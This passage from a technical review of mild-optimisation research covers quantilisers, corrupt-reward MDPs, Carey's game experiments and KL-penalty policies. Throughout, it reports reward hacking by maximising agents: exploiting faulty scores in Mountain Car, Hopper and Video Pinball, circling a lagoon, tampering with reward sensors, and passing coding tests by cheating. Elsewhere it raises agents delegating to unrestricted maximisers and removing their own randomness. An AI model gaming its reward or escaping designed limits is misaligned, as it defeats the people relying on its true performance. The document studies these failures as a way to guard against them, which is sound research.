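As the agent's knowledge improves, B falls and the agent optimises harder. In some of Gillen's toy examples, the resulting policy also drops the top of the ranking, where the estimates are too noisy, so it isn't a quantiliser. If the designers instead have a limit on the average absolute difference between proxy and true reward, as in Taylor's version, the best policy is always a quantiliser.

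The method depends on the quality of the bound, and bounds of this kind can be loose. Gillen cites a bound of about 16 percent on the error of a program that recognises handwritten digits, when the true error is estimated at 1.8 percent. A bound that is too high makes the agent more cautious than necessary, which is safer than a bound that is too low. The problem with the 100 clean tests is harder. Limits on average error commonly assume a maximum size for any single error, and Gillen's scale from 0 to 1 limits by definition how bad a policy can be rated. If some policies do far more harm than the designers' scale can express, the proposal cannot account for that harm.

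A commenter on the post worries that people will always be tempted to let the agent optimise slightly more, since each step adds little harm until it is too late. This could happen with the 10,000 plans, where lowering q from 0.14 to 0.1 reduces the true value by only 0.01, but lowering it further to 0.01 reduces the true value by another 0.86. The average score rises at both steps. Gillen accepts the point, but expects people to be somewhat less tempted to change a q derived from theory than one set by hand.

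### When a choice can be better than its score

The proof of the 1/q bound assumes that hidden costs are never negative. Carey drops this assumption and models the true reward as the proxy reward plus an unknown remainder, which can be a cost or a benefit. The designer knows only that the remainder averages at least −k under the human demonstrations. This reflects the idea that a teacher may leave something out of the instructions only if the demonstrations show it.

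A call centre might score its operators by the number of calls they finish per hour. A few operators take very long calls because they stay on the line with distressed callers, which is valuable but lowers their score. An agent that imitates all the operators still takes some of these calls, while one that draws from the fastest tenth takes none. If the fast calls also do hidden harm, for example through wrong advice, the good done on the long calls can offset it, so that the demonstrations look adequate on average even though the fastest tenth are not.

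Carey's theorems identify the policy with the best guarantee under each of three assumptions about the remainder. In the table, c is zero or positive, and max U is the highest score of any choice.

| Assumption about the remainder | Policy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Never above c | A quantiliser, possibly with q = 1 | E_Q[U] − k/q − (1 − q)c/q |
| Never below −c | The maximiser or pure imitation, whichever guarantees more | max U − c, or E_D[U] − k |
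| No limit in either direction | Pure imitation | E_D[U] − k |

When the remainder has an upper limit c, Taylor's proof needs only a small change. The quantity "c minus the remainder" is never negative, so it can replace the hidden cost. Its average is at most c + k under the demonstrations, and therefore at most (c + k)/q under the quantiliser. Rearranging gives the formula in the table, which reduces to Taylor's bound when c = 0.

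Even a modest c makes the bound much weaker. With k = 0.01 and q = 0.1, the most the quantiliser can lose to the remainder is 0.1 if c is 0, but 9.1 if c is 1. For scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the same k, pure imitation has the best guarantee once c reaches 0.49. Quantilising is therefore useful mainly where a choice can rarely be much better than its score.

If the remainder has only a lower limit, an adversary can make every choice in the quantiliser's top fraction lose the full c and put the compensating benefits in choices the quantiliser never makes. The quantiliser then gets its average score minus c. A maximiser also loses at most c but starts from a higher score, so its guarantee is better. If c is large, pure imitation has the best guarantee, because it loses at most k. With scores from 0 to 1 and k = 0.01, a maximiser guarantees 1 − c and an imitator 0.49, so maximising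 is better for any c below 0.51.

Without any limit on the remainder, every departure from the demonstrations is dangerous. Suppose people choose each of two plans half the time, and an agent chooses the first 60 percent of the time. An adversary can give the first plan a hidden harm of a million and the second a hidden benefit of a million. These average to zero for people, but the agent loses 200,000 on average. The same construction works against any policy that makes one choice more often than people do, since it must make another choice less often.

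Which assumption fits depends on the task. An agent that sorts invoices can do harm that its score doesn't record, but it is unlikely to do much unrecorded good. For an agent with wide freedom to act, human behaviour may have large benefits that the score leaves out, and the agent could lose them by imitating only the people who score best.

### Three games with a faulty score

Carey also tested quantilisers in three modified versions of standard reinforcement learning environments. In each one, the agent saw a proxy reward that differed from the true reward, and recordings of human play served as the demonstrations.

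- In Mountain Car, a car starts in a valley between two hills and should reach the finish line as quickly as possible, so the true reward is −1 for every time step. The proxy reward is how far to the right the car is at each step. Carey recorded 901 runs of manual play.
- In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot should stay up and move forward. The true reward is 1 per time step plus the distance it moves. The proxy reward is the average forward lean of its ankle over the run, which went along with good performance in the human runs. Carey reports 3,835 runs by two people. (The separate figures of 1,462 and 2,273 add up to 3,735.)
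- In Video Pinball, the proxy reward is the game's own score. Players can inflate it by trapping the ball between two bumpers and nudging the table to keep it there. The true reward subtracts a penalty for the share of time the ball spends in the trap. The 380 human runs came from an existing collection.

The imitator was a neural network trained to predict the human player's action in each situation. For the quantilisers, Carey trained the same kind of network on only the runs with the highest proxy reward, and reported results for q = 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01. A separate reinforcement learning agent maximised the proxy reward in each game.

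All three maximisers exploited the faulty score. The car stayed on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish line, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. The quantilisers got more true reward than the maximisers in all three games.

Their results against the imitator were weaker. A quantiliser clearly beat it only in Hopper, at q = 0.01, while the larger values of q brought no substantial improvement. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilisers did somewhat worse than plain imitation. The claim in the paper's abstract that quantilisation "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is therefore too generous if imitation counts as a baseline.

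The pattern is also the reverse of what the theory would suggest. Video Pinball is the only one of the three games where the remainder has an upper limit, since the penalty can only lower the true reward, so it has a guarantee and Hopper does not. Carey points to two sources of error that the theorems leave out. The quantiliser has only a sample of human runs, and the network only approximates the distribution it should draw from. The top hundredth of the runs is about 38 runs in Hopper, but only nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball. In Video Pinball, lowering q did not consistently raise the proxy reward, so the training had not produced the trade-off that the theorems describe.

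The success in Hopper also doesn't test the value of random choice, because the trained network used the average of its predicted movements at each joint instead of drawing one at random. The gain came from learning from better runs, in a game where people with a higher proxy reward also tended to have a higher true reward. This supports using a score to select demonstrations, but it is little evidence of protection against an adversarial pattern of errors. The *Quantilization* topic page on LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion has taken place, still describes quantilisers as a theoretical tool more than a practical design.

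### A maximiser with a few bits of output

One objection to quantilisers is that they amount to an older proposal, which was to make a powerful agent safe by restricting its output. According to this argument, a quantiliser scores about as well as a maximiser that may output only log₂(1/q) bits. Many researchers found the older proposal unsatisfactory because a short message can start something much larger, as when a few lines of code launch a much longer program.

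The argument has to work in both directions. First, a maximiser that can output ten bits can choose among 2¹⁰ = 1,024 plans. If the base distribution generates plans from random bits, any plan with a ten-bit description has a probability of about 1 in 1,024. The best of these plans and all others that score at least as well then make up at least 1/1,024 of the base distribution. A quantiliser with q = 1/1,024 therefore draws only from plans that score at least as well as the maximiser's choice.

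A maximiser that can output only a thirteen-bit number can match the typical performance of the same quantiliser. A computer can draw a long numbered list of plans from the base distribution. On average, one plan in 1,024 belongs to the top 1/1,024, so the first 8,192 plans almost certainly include at least one. The maximiser can select that plan by outputting its number, which takes thirteen bits. This is three more than the ten bits needed to number 1,024 plans, and the difference stays at three bits however small q is.

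Gillen accepts a similar equivalence and measures an agent's search by the logarithm of 1/q, which corresponds to the number of times the agent can halve the set of possibilities. By this measure, the best quantiliser for the 10,000 plans uses 2.8 bits and the maximiser uses 13.3. Gillen adds, as a very rough intuition, that a 0.001-quantiliser based on human behaviour would be about as capable as a one-in-a-thousand person.

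The objection is strongest when the base distribution is random noise. Nearly all random motor commands make a humanoid robot twitch on the floor, so a quantiliser that draws from them needs an extremely small q to get the robot to make a cup of coffee. The factor 1/q is then so large that the bound on hidden harm is useless.

With a human base distribution, the same equivalence looks harmless. Suppose people steer the robot by remote control and make coffee half the time. A quantiliser with q = 0.25 draws from the best quarter of their attempts, so it succeeds every time, and it uses only two bits. Those two bits can only help to select among things that people would do with the controls, so they can't describe a new and dangerous plan. The safety comes from the base distribution, and q determines how much of it the agent gives up for a higher score.

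The equivalence also holds only for the score. A maximiser with one fixed list of plans always picks the same plan, so it lacks the protection against an adversary that a random draw gives.

A base distribution of human behaviour also helps with a loophole in older proposals for agents that settle for "good enough". Such an agent could build a maximiser to do its work, since this is an effective way to reach almost any target. MIRI suggests that a quantiliser would usually avoid this if such delegation is very unlikely under the base distribution. If people would build an unrestricted maximiser once in a million attempts, a 0.01-quantiliser would do so at most once in 10,000.

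An agent that can modify itself might remove its own randomness. Gillen acknowledges that quantilisers are not always stable against this, and suggests penalising policies that gain much more power than expected. A later post, *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization*, argues that with a suitable form of worst-case reasoning, an agent would have no incentive to stop choosing at random, however capable it became.

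## Drawing among high-reward states when some rewards are corrupt

A quantiliser needs a base distribution that its designers trust, and an agent in an unfamiliar environment may not have one. Everitt and colleagues propose an agent that draws at random among states whose observed reward reaches a threshold. It relies instead on a limit on how many states have a wrong, or corrupt, reward. If at most one state in a thousand is corrupt and high rewards are common, the agent earns at most 0.06 less per step than a perfectly informed one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Under similar conditions, an agent that maximises observed reward can earn almost 1 less per step.

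### A reward function with faults in it

The usual model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process or MDP, combines states, actions and rewards with the probability of each next state after each action. Everitt and colleagues' version, the corrupt reward MDP, gives each state a true reward between 0 and 1 and adds a corruption function C, which turns the true reward into the observed one:

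observed reward of s = C(s, true reward of s)

C leaves the reward unchanged in ordinary states, but in the shower that short-circuits the house robot's sensor, it returns 1 whatever the true reward is. The agent always knows which state it is in, but it sees only the reward C returns, not the true reward. C stays the same over time, so the model leaves out errors that the agent's own actions cause.

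The agent knows only that its environment belongs to a given class. Its worst-case regret is its largest regret in any environment in that class, with rewards summed over all steps. The bounds below are on the average regret per step over an unlimited run, so they exclude the agent's losses while exploring.

### Two worlds with the same observations

If any pattern of corruption is possible, no agent is guaranteed to do well. Suppose a robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen. In one possible world, both rewards are correct. In another, the shower is truly worth 0 and the kitchen 1, and corruption has swapped them. The robot observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way. If it spends 70 percent of its time in the shower, it loses 0.3 per step in the first world and 0.7 in the second. However it divides its time, the two losses add up to 1, so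 one of them is at least 0.5.

Everitt and colleagues turn this into a general proof, which they call a no-free-lunch theorem:

1. Take any environment, replace every true reward r with 1 − r, and adjust the corruption function so that the observed rewards stay the same.
2. The agent can't tell the two environments apart. If it collects a total of G over t steps in the original, it therefore collects t − G in the mirror image.
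3. Let M be the most that any policy could collect in the original, and m the least. The most that any policy could collect in the mirror image is t − m.
4. The agent's regret is M − G in the original and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirror image. Together these make M − m, so one of them is at least half of M − m.

M − m is the largest regret any policy could have in the original environment. If we start the argument from the environment where this gap is widest, it follows that every agent's worst-case regret is at least half the largest possible regret.

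With many states, the worst case is worse than the factor of one half suggests. Suppose an agent can stay in any of 100 states and observes the same reward in all of them. It must spend 1 percent of its time or less in at least one state, and that state could have a true reward of 1 while the others have 0. Its worst-case loss is therefore at least 0.99 per step. Picking a state at random and staying there achieves this minimum, which fits the paper's remark that without some assumption "no agent can outperform a random agent".

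The proof also suggests that assuming a limit on how many states are corrupt would help. If every observed reward in one world is correct, every observed reward in its mirror image is wrong, except in states where the true reward is exactly 0.5. A designer who can rule out corruption that widespread can rule out the mirror image.

### Four assumptions and how realistic they are

The main guarantee for the random draw depends on four assumptions. The first is that at most q states are corrupt. As with the faulty machines earlier, q is a count, not the fraction that a quantiliser keeps. This assumption limits the number of errors but not their size. Everitt and colleagues considered assuming that every observed reward is close to the true one, but all their examples, including the lagoon and the shower, violate this.

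Whether corrupt states are rare can depend on how the designer divides the world into states. Suppose the designer of a cleaning robot divides a flat into 100 squares, and the reward is corrupt only in the shower, which is one square, or 1 percent of the states. If the robot also records the water temperature in the shower at 50 levels, the shower becomes 50 states out of 149, or about a third. Nothing in the flat has changed, but an agent that gives each state an equal chance is now much more likely to draw the shower. The designer's list of states therefore acts as a base distribution.

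The second assumption is that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it can never get trapped. The agent needs this because it visits every state before choosing one. A robot that could fall down the stairs and not get up again doesn't meet this condition. Visiting every state also requires a finite number of states, and it is tolerable only if a single visit can't do lasting harm, which the model guarantees by keeping every reward between 0 and 1.

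The third assumption is that the agent can stay in any state it likes. Everitt and colleagues say this typically fails outside toy problems and bandits (repeated choices among the same few options). They include it because it simplifies the theory and strengthens their negative results, which hold even for agents with this much control.

Finally, high rewards must be common. For every δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of the states may have a true reward below δ. At least half of the states must therefore have a true reward of 0.5 or more, and at least a tenth must have 0.9 or more. Everitt and colleagues concede that rewards are often sparse in practice, but they argue that there are usually many ways of getting some reward, so a weaker version of this assumption may often hold.

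### A belief about the errors is not enough

One might expect an agent to do well under these assumptions if it treats the observed reward as evidence about the true reward instead of as its goal. The paper's Bayesian agent does this by starting with a probability for each environment in the class, updating these probabilities as it observes rewards, and maximising the expected true reward. It avoids a high reward if it has reason to think that the reward is false.

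Everitt and colleagues prove that this agent and an agent that maximises observed reward can both still do almost as badly as possible. For some classes of environments that meet all four assumptions and allow two corrupt states, both agents have a worst-case regret of 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. With 100 such states, the worst-case regret is 0.99 per step.

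The proof uses an environment in which the agent can move to any state in one step and every true reward is at least 1/n. After visiting every state, the Bayesian agent settles on the one it expects to be best, say the garden. The class also contains an environment with the same observed rewards in which the garden's true reward is only 1/n and the cellar, which has the lowest observed reward, has a true reward of 1. Only these two states are corrupt, and high rewards are still common because the cellar replaces the garden as a high-reward state. The agent's observations can't distinguish the two environments, so it goes to the garden and earns 1/n per step, while an agent that knows the true rewards earns 1 per step in the cellar.

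(If the state the agent prefers is the one with the lowest observed reward, the proof needs no corruption, since that reward can simply be correct.)

The theorem is a weaker objection to Bayesian reasoning than it may appear, because it concerns the environment where the agent's belief is most misleading. By the averaging argument, an agent whose probabilities are right would gain nothing by randomising. The theorem also requires that, in at least one environment, the agent strictly prefers a single state after exploring. A belief that spreads probability very evenly could leave several states tied, but Everitt and colleagues note that almost all beliefs meet the condition.

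More exploration doesn't help, because the agent can observe a state's reward only from within that state. Every visit to a corrupt state gives the same false reward, and no other observation contradicts it. Checking a state's reward from outside that state would help, but the random draw is meant for agents that can't do this.

### How the bound follows

After visiting every state, the quantilising agent picks one uniformly at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ and stays there.

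Suppose K states reach the threshold. At most q of them are corrupt, and in the worst case those are worth 0. The others have a true reward of at least δ, since their observed rewards are correct. The agent's average true reward per step is therefore at least

δ(1 − q/K)

If high rewards are common, K is at least (1 − δ)|S|, where |S| is the total number of states. Writing c for the corrupt share q/|S|, and x for 1 − δ, the guarantee becomes

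(1 − x)(1 − c/x) = 1 + c − x − c/x

Here x is the most the agent gives up by accepting rewards below 1, and c/x is its greatest possible chance of drawing a corrupt state. Lowering the threshold increases x and reduces c/x. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at x = √c, where the guarantee is (1 − √c)². Since no agent can earn more than 1 per step, the regret is at most

1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))²

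The assumption that high rewards are common concerns true rewards, but K counts observed ones, so corruption could push some good states below the threshold. This step needs more care than it gets in the paper, though the bound still holds. A corrupt state that hides a good reward can't also add a worthless state to the draw, and adding a worthless state does more damage as long as good states outnumber corrupt ones. In the worst case, the draw therefore contains q worthless states and at least (1 − δ)|S| good ones, which is slightly better than the formula assumes.

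| Share of states that are corrupt | Best threshold δ | Guaranteed true reward | Largest possible regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 4% | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

With two corrupt states out of 100, the randomising agent's regret is at most 0.26, while the Bayesian agent's can reach 0.99. But the limit depends on the square root of the corrupt share, so it falls slowly as that share shrinks. Reducing the limit from 0.19 to 0.02 requires cutting the corrupt share from one state in 100 to one in 10,000.

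The actual loss can be smaller than the bound. In the earlier example with 100 states, a threshold of 0.9 guarantees an average true reward of 0.81 when one state is corrupt, but the draw averages 0.86 even if the worst state falsely shows a reward of 1.

The result is closely related to Taylor's bound for quantilisers. A corrupt state can hide a cost of at most 1, so if the base distribution gives every state the same probability, the average hidden cost is at most c. A quantiliser that keeps the top fraction x loses at most c/x to hidden costs. Its guarantee is therefore 1 − x − c/x, which differs from the formula above only by the small term c.

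When few states score highly, a quantiliser accepts lower scores until it has filled its fraction, so the limit on its density ratio stays the same. An agent with a fixed threshold draws only from the states that pass it, so if only one passes, the agent goes there every time, as a maximiser would.

To set the threshold well, the designer needs an estimate of the number of corrupt states, and guessing too low weakens the guarantee more than guessing too high. If she assumes that 0.1 percent are corrupt when 1 percent are, she guarantees 0.66 instead of the 0.81 that a correct estimate would give. If she assumes 1 percent when only 0.1 percent are, she guarantees 0.89 instead of 0.94. Everitt and colleagues leave open how an agent might adjust the threshold as it learns. They show that ordinary noise in the rewards doesn't change the long-run bound, because the agent can revisit each state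 until it knows the average observed reward precisely.

### Why it matters what the agent draws from

Many reinforcement learning agents already act partly at random to keep exploring. An ε-greedy agent usually takes the action it estimates is best, but with a small probability ε it picks any action at random. A softmax agent gives every action some probability, which grows exponentially with the action's estimated value. Everitt and colleagues show that neither method has a guarantee comparable to the one for drawing at random among high-reward states.

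Their counterexample is the environment described earlier, in which one action leads to an uncorrupted state and all the others lead to a corrupt one with a slightly higher observed reward. With 100 actions and ε = 0.1, an ε-greedy agent chooses the corrupt state 99.9 percent of the time. Raising ε to 1 only reduces this to 99 percent. A softmax agent can't get below 99 percent either, because each of the 99 bad actions has a higher estimated value than the good one and so gets at least as much probability. Choosing at random between the two states lowers the figure to 50 percent.

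A quantiliser would fail in the same way if its base distribution gave equal probability to every action. Actions leading to the corrupt state would already have 99 percent of the base probability, so limiting the density ratio would give little protection. Drawing among states works better here because the corrupt region counts as one state, however many actions lead to it.

In most tasks, however, an agent can't earn a high reward by staying in one state. In the boat race, for example, the boat scores points by moving from target to target. The agent could instead draw among whole policies with a high observed reward, but this can fail too. Many policies may pass through the same corrupt state by different routes, while policies that avoid that state earn less and miss the threshold. In the boat race, the draw could be among many policies that all circle the lagoon.

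Everitt and colleagues therefore track which states supply each policy's reward. They assume that every fixed policy eventually spends a stable share of its time in each state, wherever it starts. A state's contribution to a policy's reward is that share of time multiplied by the state's observed reward. A set of n states supports a policy at level δ if each state contributes at least δ/n. The policy then earns at least δ in observed reward, and this amount doesn't depend too heavily on any one state.

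For example, suppose a policy circles through four states with observed rewards of 0, 1, 0 and 1. It spends a quarter of its time in each, so the two rewarding states contribute 0.25 each and together support the policy at level 0.5. If one of those two is corrupt and its true reward is 0, the policy still earns 0.25.

The general agent works as follows:

1. It estimates how much reward every possible fixed policy earns in the long run and which states supply it.
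2. It chooses sets of states that don't overlap, each supporting one policy at level δ, so that together they cover as many states as possible.
3. It draws one state uniformly at random from all these sets.
4. It follows the policy whose set contains that state.

A policy that relies on more states is therefore more likely to be chosen. Suppose four states support policy A and a fifth supports policy B, all with an observed reward of 0.5. The agent follows A with probability 0.8. If B's state is corrupt, A still earns 0.5, so the agent's average reward is at least 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If one of A's states is corrupt, A still earns at least 0.375, so the average is at least 0.8 × 0.375 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.4. The guaranteed average is the same whichever one of the five states an adversary corrupts.

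The guarantee has the same form as before, δ(1 − q/K), where K is now the number of states in all the sets together. But δ is usually much smaller. If a boat reaches a target on only one step in 20, no set can support its policy at a level δ above 0.05, so the limit on regret, measured against an agent that earns 1 on every step, is above 0.95.

Everitt and colleagues consider even this a significant improvement, because it keeps the regret away from 1. But a low regret means little if no policy can earn more than 0.05 per step, because every policy then has a regret of at most 0.05. The guarantee is more informative as a minimum on true reward. If one in 20 of the supporting states is corrupt, the agent still earns at least 0.0475 per step, which is 95 percent of what any policy could earn.

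No one could run this agent on a problem of realistic size, and its designers say they define it only for theoretical purposes. A grid of 25 tiles with five possible actions per tile has 5²⁵ (about 300 million billion) policies that always take the same action on the same tile. The agent would have to estimate the long-run reward of each one before starting the second step, which is itself a hard search problem.

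Circling in the lagoon scored only about 20 percent more than a good race, so the paper speculates that such an agent would probably need to give up only about that much observed reward to include many winning routes in the draw. Tampering with the reward channel is a harder case because it might score far more than any policy that doesn't tamper, and the threshold would then have to be low to include those policies at all. Everitt and colleagues suggest that the agent may still be less likely to tamper, because overriding a sensor could take a rare and deliberate sequence of actions.

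### A grid with one false tile

Everitt and colleagues also tested the simpler agent, which draws a single state, on a grid of 25 tiles. One, two or four tiles were goals with a true reward of 0.9. A corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. Empty tiles gave 0.1, and walking into a wall gave 0. The agent could move in four directions or stay put, and the grid never reset.

They compared the quantilising agent, at thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, with two versions of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action from experience. One version chose actions by the ε-greedy rule with ε = 0.1, and the other by softmax. They ran each agent 100 times for a million steps. The table shows the average true reward per step, and its last row gives the prediction explained below the table.

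| Agent | One goal | Two goals | Four goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, ε-greedy | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Q-learning, softmax | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |
| Prediction for a uniform draw | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

The ε-greedy agent spent about nine tenths of its time on the corrupt tile. With four goals, its observed reward averaged 0.924, about the same as the quantilising agents' averages of 0.915 to 0.926, although their true reward was more than 70 times as high as its own.

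The agent's definition implies that the choice among the three thresholds should make no difference, because all of them admit the goal tiles and the corrupt tile but exclude the empty tiles. With g goals, the agent has a g/(g + 1) chance of drawing a goal tile, so its true reward should average 0.9 × g/(g + 1).

The results for two and four goals fit this well. The standard error of an average over 100 runs is about 0.04, and the largest deviation, 0.504 instead of 0.60, is a little over two standard errors. The paper says that the best threshold varies with the number of goals, but for two and four goals the differences between thresholds could be due to chance.

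The more general formula, δ(1 − q/K), applies to this grid. At a threshold of 0.8, it guarantees an average of at least 0.40 with one goal, 0.53 with two and 0.64 with four. The 4 percent row of the earlier table doesn't apply, even though one tile in 25 is corrupt, because most tiles are nearly worthless.

With four goals, the standard deviation of the quantilising agent's true reward across runs was between 0.32 and 0.39, while the ε-greedy agent's was close to zero. The quantilising agent draws a state only once per run and then stays there for nearly a million steps, so each run earns either about 0.9 per step or about nothing, and longer runs would not reduce the variation.

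The published averages are enough to estimate how many runs ended on the corrupt tile. Only that tile's observed reward differs from its true reward, and the difference is 1, so the average observed reward minus the average true reward is the share of time the agent spent there. With four goals and a threshold of 0.2, this share is 0.918 − 0.738 = 0.18, so about 18 of the 100 runs ended on the corrupt tile. At the other two thresholds, the numbers are 26 and 15. A uniform draw would give 20 on average.

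The corrupt tile always had the highest observed reward, so a fixed rule that went to the second-highest tile would have earned 0.9 in every run. The grid therefore shows the benefit of accepting less than the maximum, but not of drawing at random.

### The unexplained runs with one goal

With one goal, the averages at the two higher thresholds, 0.133 and 0.049, are seven and nine standard errors below the predicted 0.45. They are also below the minimums that the theorem guarantees at these thresholds, 0.25 and 0.40. At a threshold of 0.8, the agent did worse than one that picked one of the 25 tiles at random and stayed there, which would average about 0.13.

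Subtracting the average true reward from the average observed reward shows that the agent spent 46, 81 and 93 percent of its time on the corrupt tile at thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. A uniform draw between the goal and the corrupt tile would give about 50 percent at every threshold, so the agent wasn't choosing evenly between the two tiles at 0.5 and 0.8.

The figures contain a second discrepancy, in the one-goal case. Dividing the average true reward by the share of time spent away from the corrupt tile gives the true reward per step during that time. This should be 0.90 for an agent that stays on a goal, and it is 0.90 at every threshold with two or four goals. With one goal, it is 0.70 at every threshold. The reported standard deviations of 0.35, 0.27 and 0.18 also match 100 runs that each earned either 0.7 or nothing.

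The single goal may have given a reward of 0.7 in these runs instead of the stated 0.9. It would then have missed the threshold of 0.8, leaving only the corrupt tile to draw from. This would explain most of the result at 0.8, but not the 7 percent of the time the agent spent elsewhere. It wouldn't explain the result at 0.5, since a goal worth 0.7 would still pass that threshold. The figures aren't enough to determine what happened, because an agent that spent a quarter of its time on empty tiles and the rest on a goal worth 0.9 would also average 0.7.

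The paper doesn't explain the shortfall. *AIXIjs*, by Aslanides, documents the software that ran the experiments, but its list of agents omits the quantilising one. In the shorter conference version of their paper, Everitt and colleagues report only the runs with four goals, which gave similar results at every threshold. They warn there that the loss may be much greater when many states are corrupt or high rewards are scarce.

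The grid with one goal is such a case even if the program works perfectly. One good tile and one corrupt tile pass the threshold, so a uniform draw earns only half of the available 0.9. Adding empty tiles could make corrupt states arbitrarily rare, but it wouldn't improve these odds, because the agent never draws from them.

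## Entropy, KL and chi-squared penalties compared with quantilisers

To limit over-optimisation by a learning agent, developers usually subtract a penalty from its score for departing from a base distribution, instead of drawing from a top fraction. The resulting policy still chooses at random, but its choices depend on the size of each score as well as its rank. In the example with 10,000 plans, the best policy under the usual penalty averages 0.54, compared with 0.86 for the best quantiliser. If the flawed plan scored 10 instead of 2, the same policy would pick it about nine times in ten.

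### From a penalty to a policy

The entropy of a policy π measures how evenly it spreads its probability:

H(π) = −Σ π(a) ln π(a)

Entropy is zero for a fixed choice and reaches its maximum, ln n, for a uniform draw among n choices. In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, the agent maximises its reward plus a bonus proportional to entropy. The KL divergence from a base distribution D is:

KL(π‖D) = Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/D(a))

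If D is uniform over n choices, the KL divergence of π from D equals ln n − H(π). An entropy bonus and a penalty on this divergence therefore differ only by a constant, so the same policy is best under both.

Write U(a) for the proxy reward of a choice and 1/β for the weight of the penalty. The agent maximises

E_π[U] − (1/β) KL(π‖D)

and the best policy multiplies each base probability by an exponential factor:

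π*(a) = D(a) exp(βU(a)) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this formula for U(a) and substituting the result into the objective gives (1/β)(ln Z − KL(π‖π*)). A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the objective is highest at π = π*.

This exponential policy equals the base distribution D at β = 0 and approaches a maximiser as β grows. If D is uniform, it is the softmax rule, which fails when many actions lead to the same corrupt state. Developers use the KL version when they train language models on human feedback, with the model before reward training as D. They often adjust β during training to keep the divergence near a target, as Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso note in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024).

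### The exponential policy and the 10,000 plans

In the example, the base distribution is uniform, and the one flawed plan scores 2 but is worth −100.

| β | Chance of drawing the flawed plan | Average value of the sound plans drawn | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 1.2 | 0.06% | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.17% | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.63% | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 7% | 0.81 | −6.2 |
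| 10 | 96% | 0.90 | −96 |

The average peaks near β = 1.2, at only 0.05 more than a random draw. At that β, the flawed plan has a density ratio of 5.7. A quantiliser with the same ratio would average 0.85, because it would put the rest of its probability on the best sound plans. The exponential policy can't do this. At β = 1.2, it draws the best sound plan only 3.3 times as often as the worst sound one, and a higher β would widen that gap but also make the flawed plan more likely.

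If the flawed plan scores 10, its exponential factor at β = 1.2 rises from about 11 to about 163,000. The policy then picks it 89 percent of the time and averages about −89. The quantiliser still averages 0.86, because the flawed plan was already at the top of the ranking.

Even a small positive β makes the exponential policy worse than the random draw (β = 0) here. As β rises from 0, the average true value initially changes at a rate equal to the covariance between score and true value under the base distribution. With the flawed plan scored at 10, this covariance is about −0.01, even though the other 9,999 scores are exactly right.

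Capping the score at 1 restores much of the protection, because the flawed plan then ties with the best sound plan. With the cap, the exponential policy averages 0.80 near β = 10.

A pass-or-fail check, such as the automatic tests for coding tasks, caps the score in the same way. All passing answers get the same exponential factor, so their relative frequencies are the same as in the base model. If 1% of the base model's passing answers are cheats, 1% of the policy's passing answers are too, whatever the value of β. This holds for the exact optimum, which training only approximates. Without the penalty, a policy that always passes by cheating scores as well as one that always passes honestly.

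### The adversary behind the penalty

Several papers interpret these penalties as protection against an adversary who can change the rewards within a budget. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2019) showed this for entropy bonuses. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) extended it to any convex penalty. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) worked out the budget for KL penalties.

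Let Δ(a) be the amount by which the adversary lowers the reward of choice a, with a negative value if he raises it. Under a KL penalty, he may make any changes that satisfy

Σ D(a) exp(βΔ(a)) ≤ 1

The most he can take from a policy π is exactly its penalty, (1/β) KL(π‖D). The proof compares the two:

E_π[Δ] − (1/β) KL(π‖D) = (1/β) Σ π(a) ln(D(a) exp(βΔ(a)) / π(a)) ≤ (1/β) ln Σ D(a) exp(βΔ(a)) ≤ 0

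The first inequality holds because an average of logarithms is never more than the logarithm of the average. The adversary reaches the limit by setting Δ(a) to (1/β) ln(π(a)/D(a)), which lowers the reward of every choice that is more probable under π than under D. The penalised objective is therefore the policy's average reward in the worst case, and the exponential policy maximises it.

Since every term in the budget is positive, none can exceed 1. For a choice with base probability p, this means that the adversary can lower the reward by at most

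(1/β) ln(1/p)

A quantiliser's guarantee covers much larger losses on rare choices than the exponential policy's does. If hidden costs average k under the base distribution, it covers a loss of up to k/p on a choice with probability p. In the 10,000-plan example, where k is 0.0102, this includes the flawed plan's actual error of 102, while the exponential policy's guarantee at β = 1.2 covers at most 7.7. For a choice with a probability of one in a million, the limits would be 10,200 for the quantiliser and 11.5 for the exponential policy. Making a choice ten times rarer multiplies the quantiliser's limit by ten but adds only 1.9 to the exponential policy's.

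Even the limit of 7.7 is generous. If the adversary lowers one reward and leaves the others alone, the sum goes above 1 and he breaks his budget. As Brekelmans and colleagues point out, he has to balance every decrease with increases elsewhere. A proxy reward with a few hidden harms and no hidden benefits is therefore outside the set of errors that the guarantee covers. A designer can extend the guarantee to such errors by adding a term to the bound:

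E_π[c] ≤ (1/β) KL(π‖D) + (1/β) ln E_D[exp(βc)]

The extra term is small for mild errors, but for the flawed plan at β = 1.2 it is about 94.

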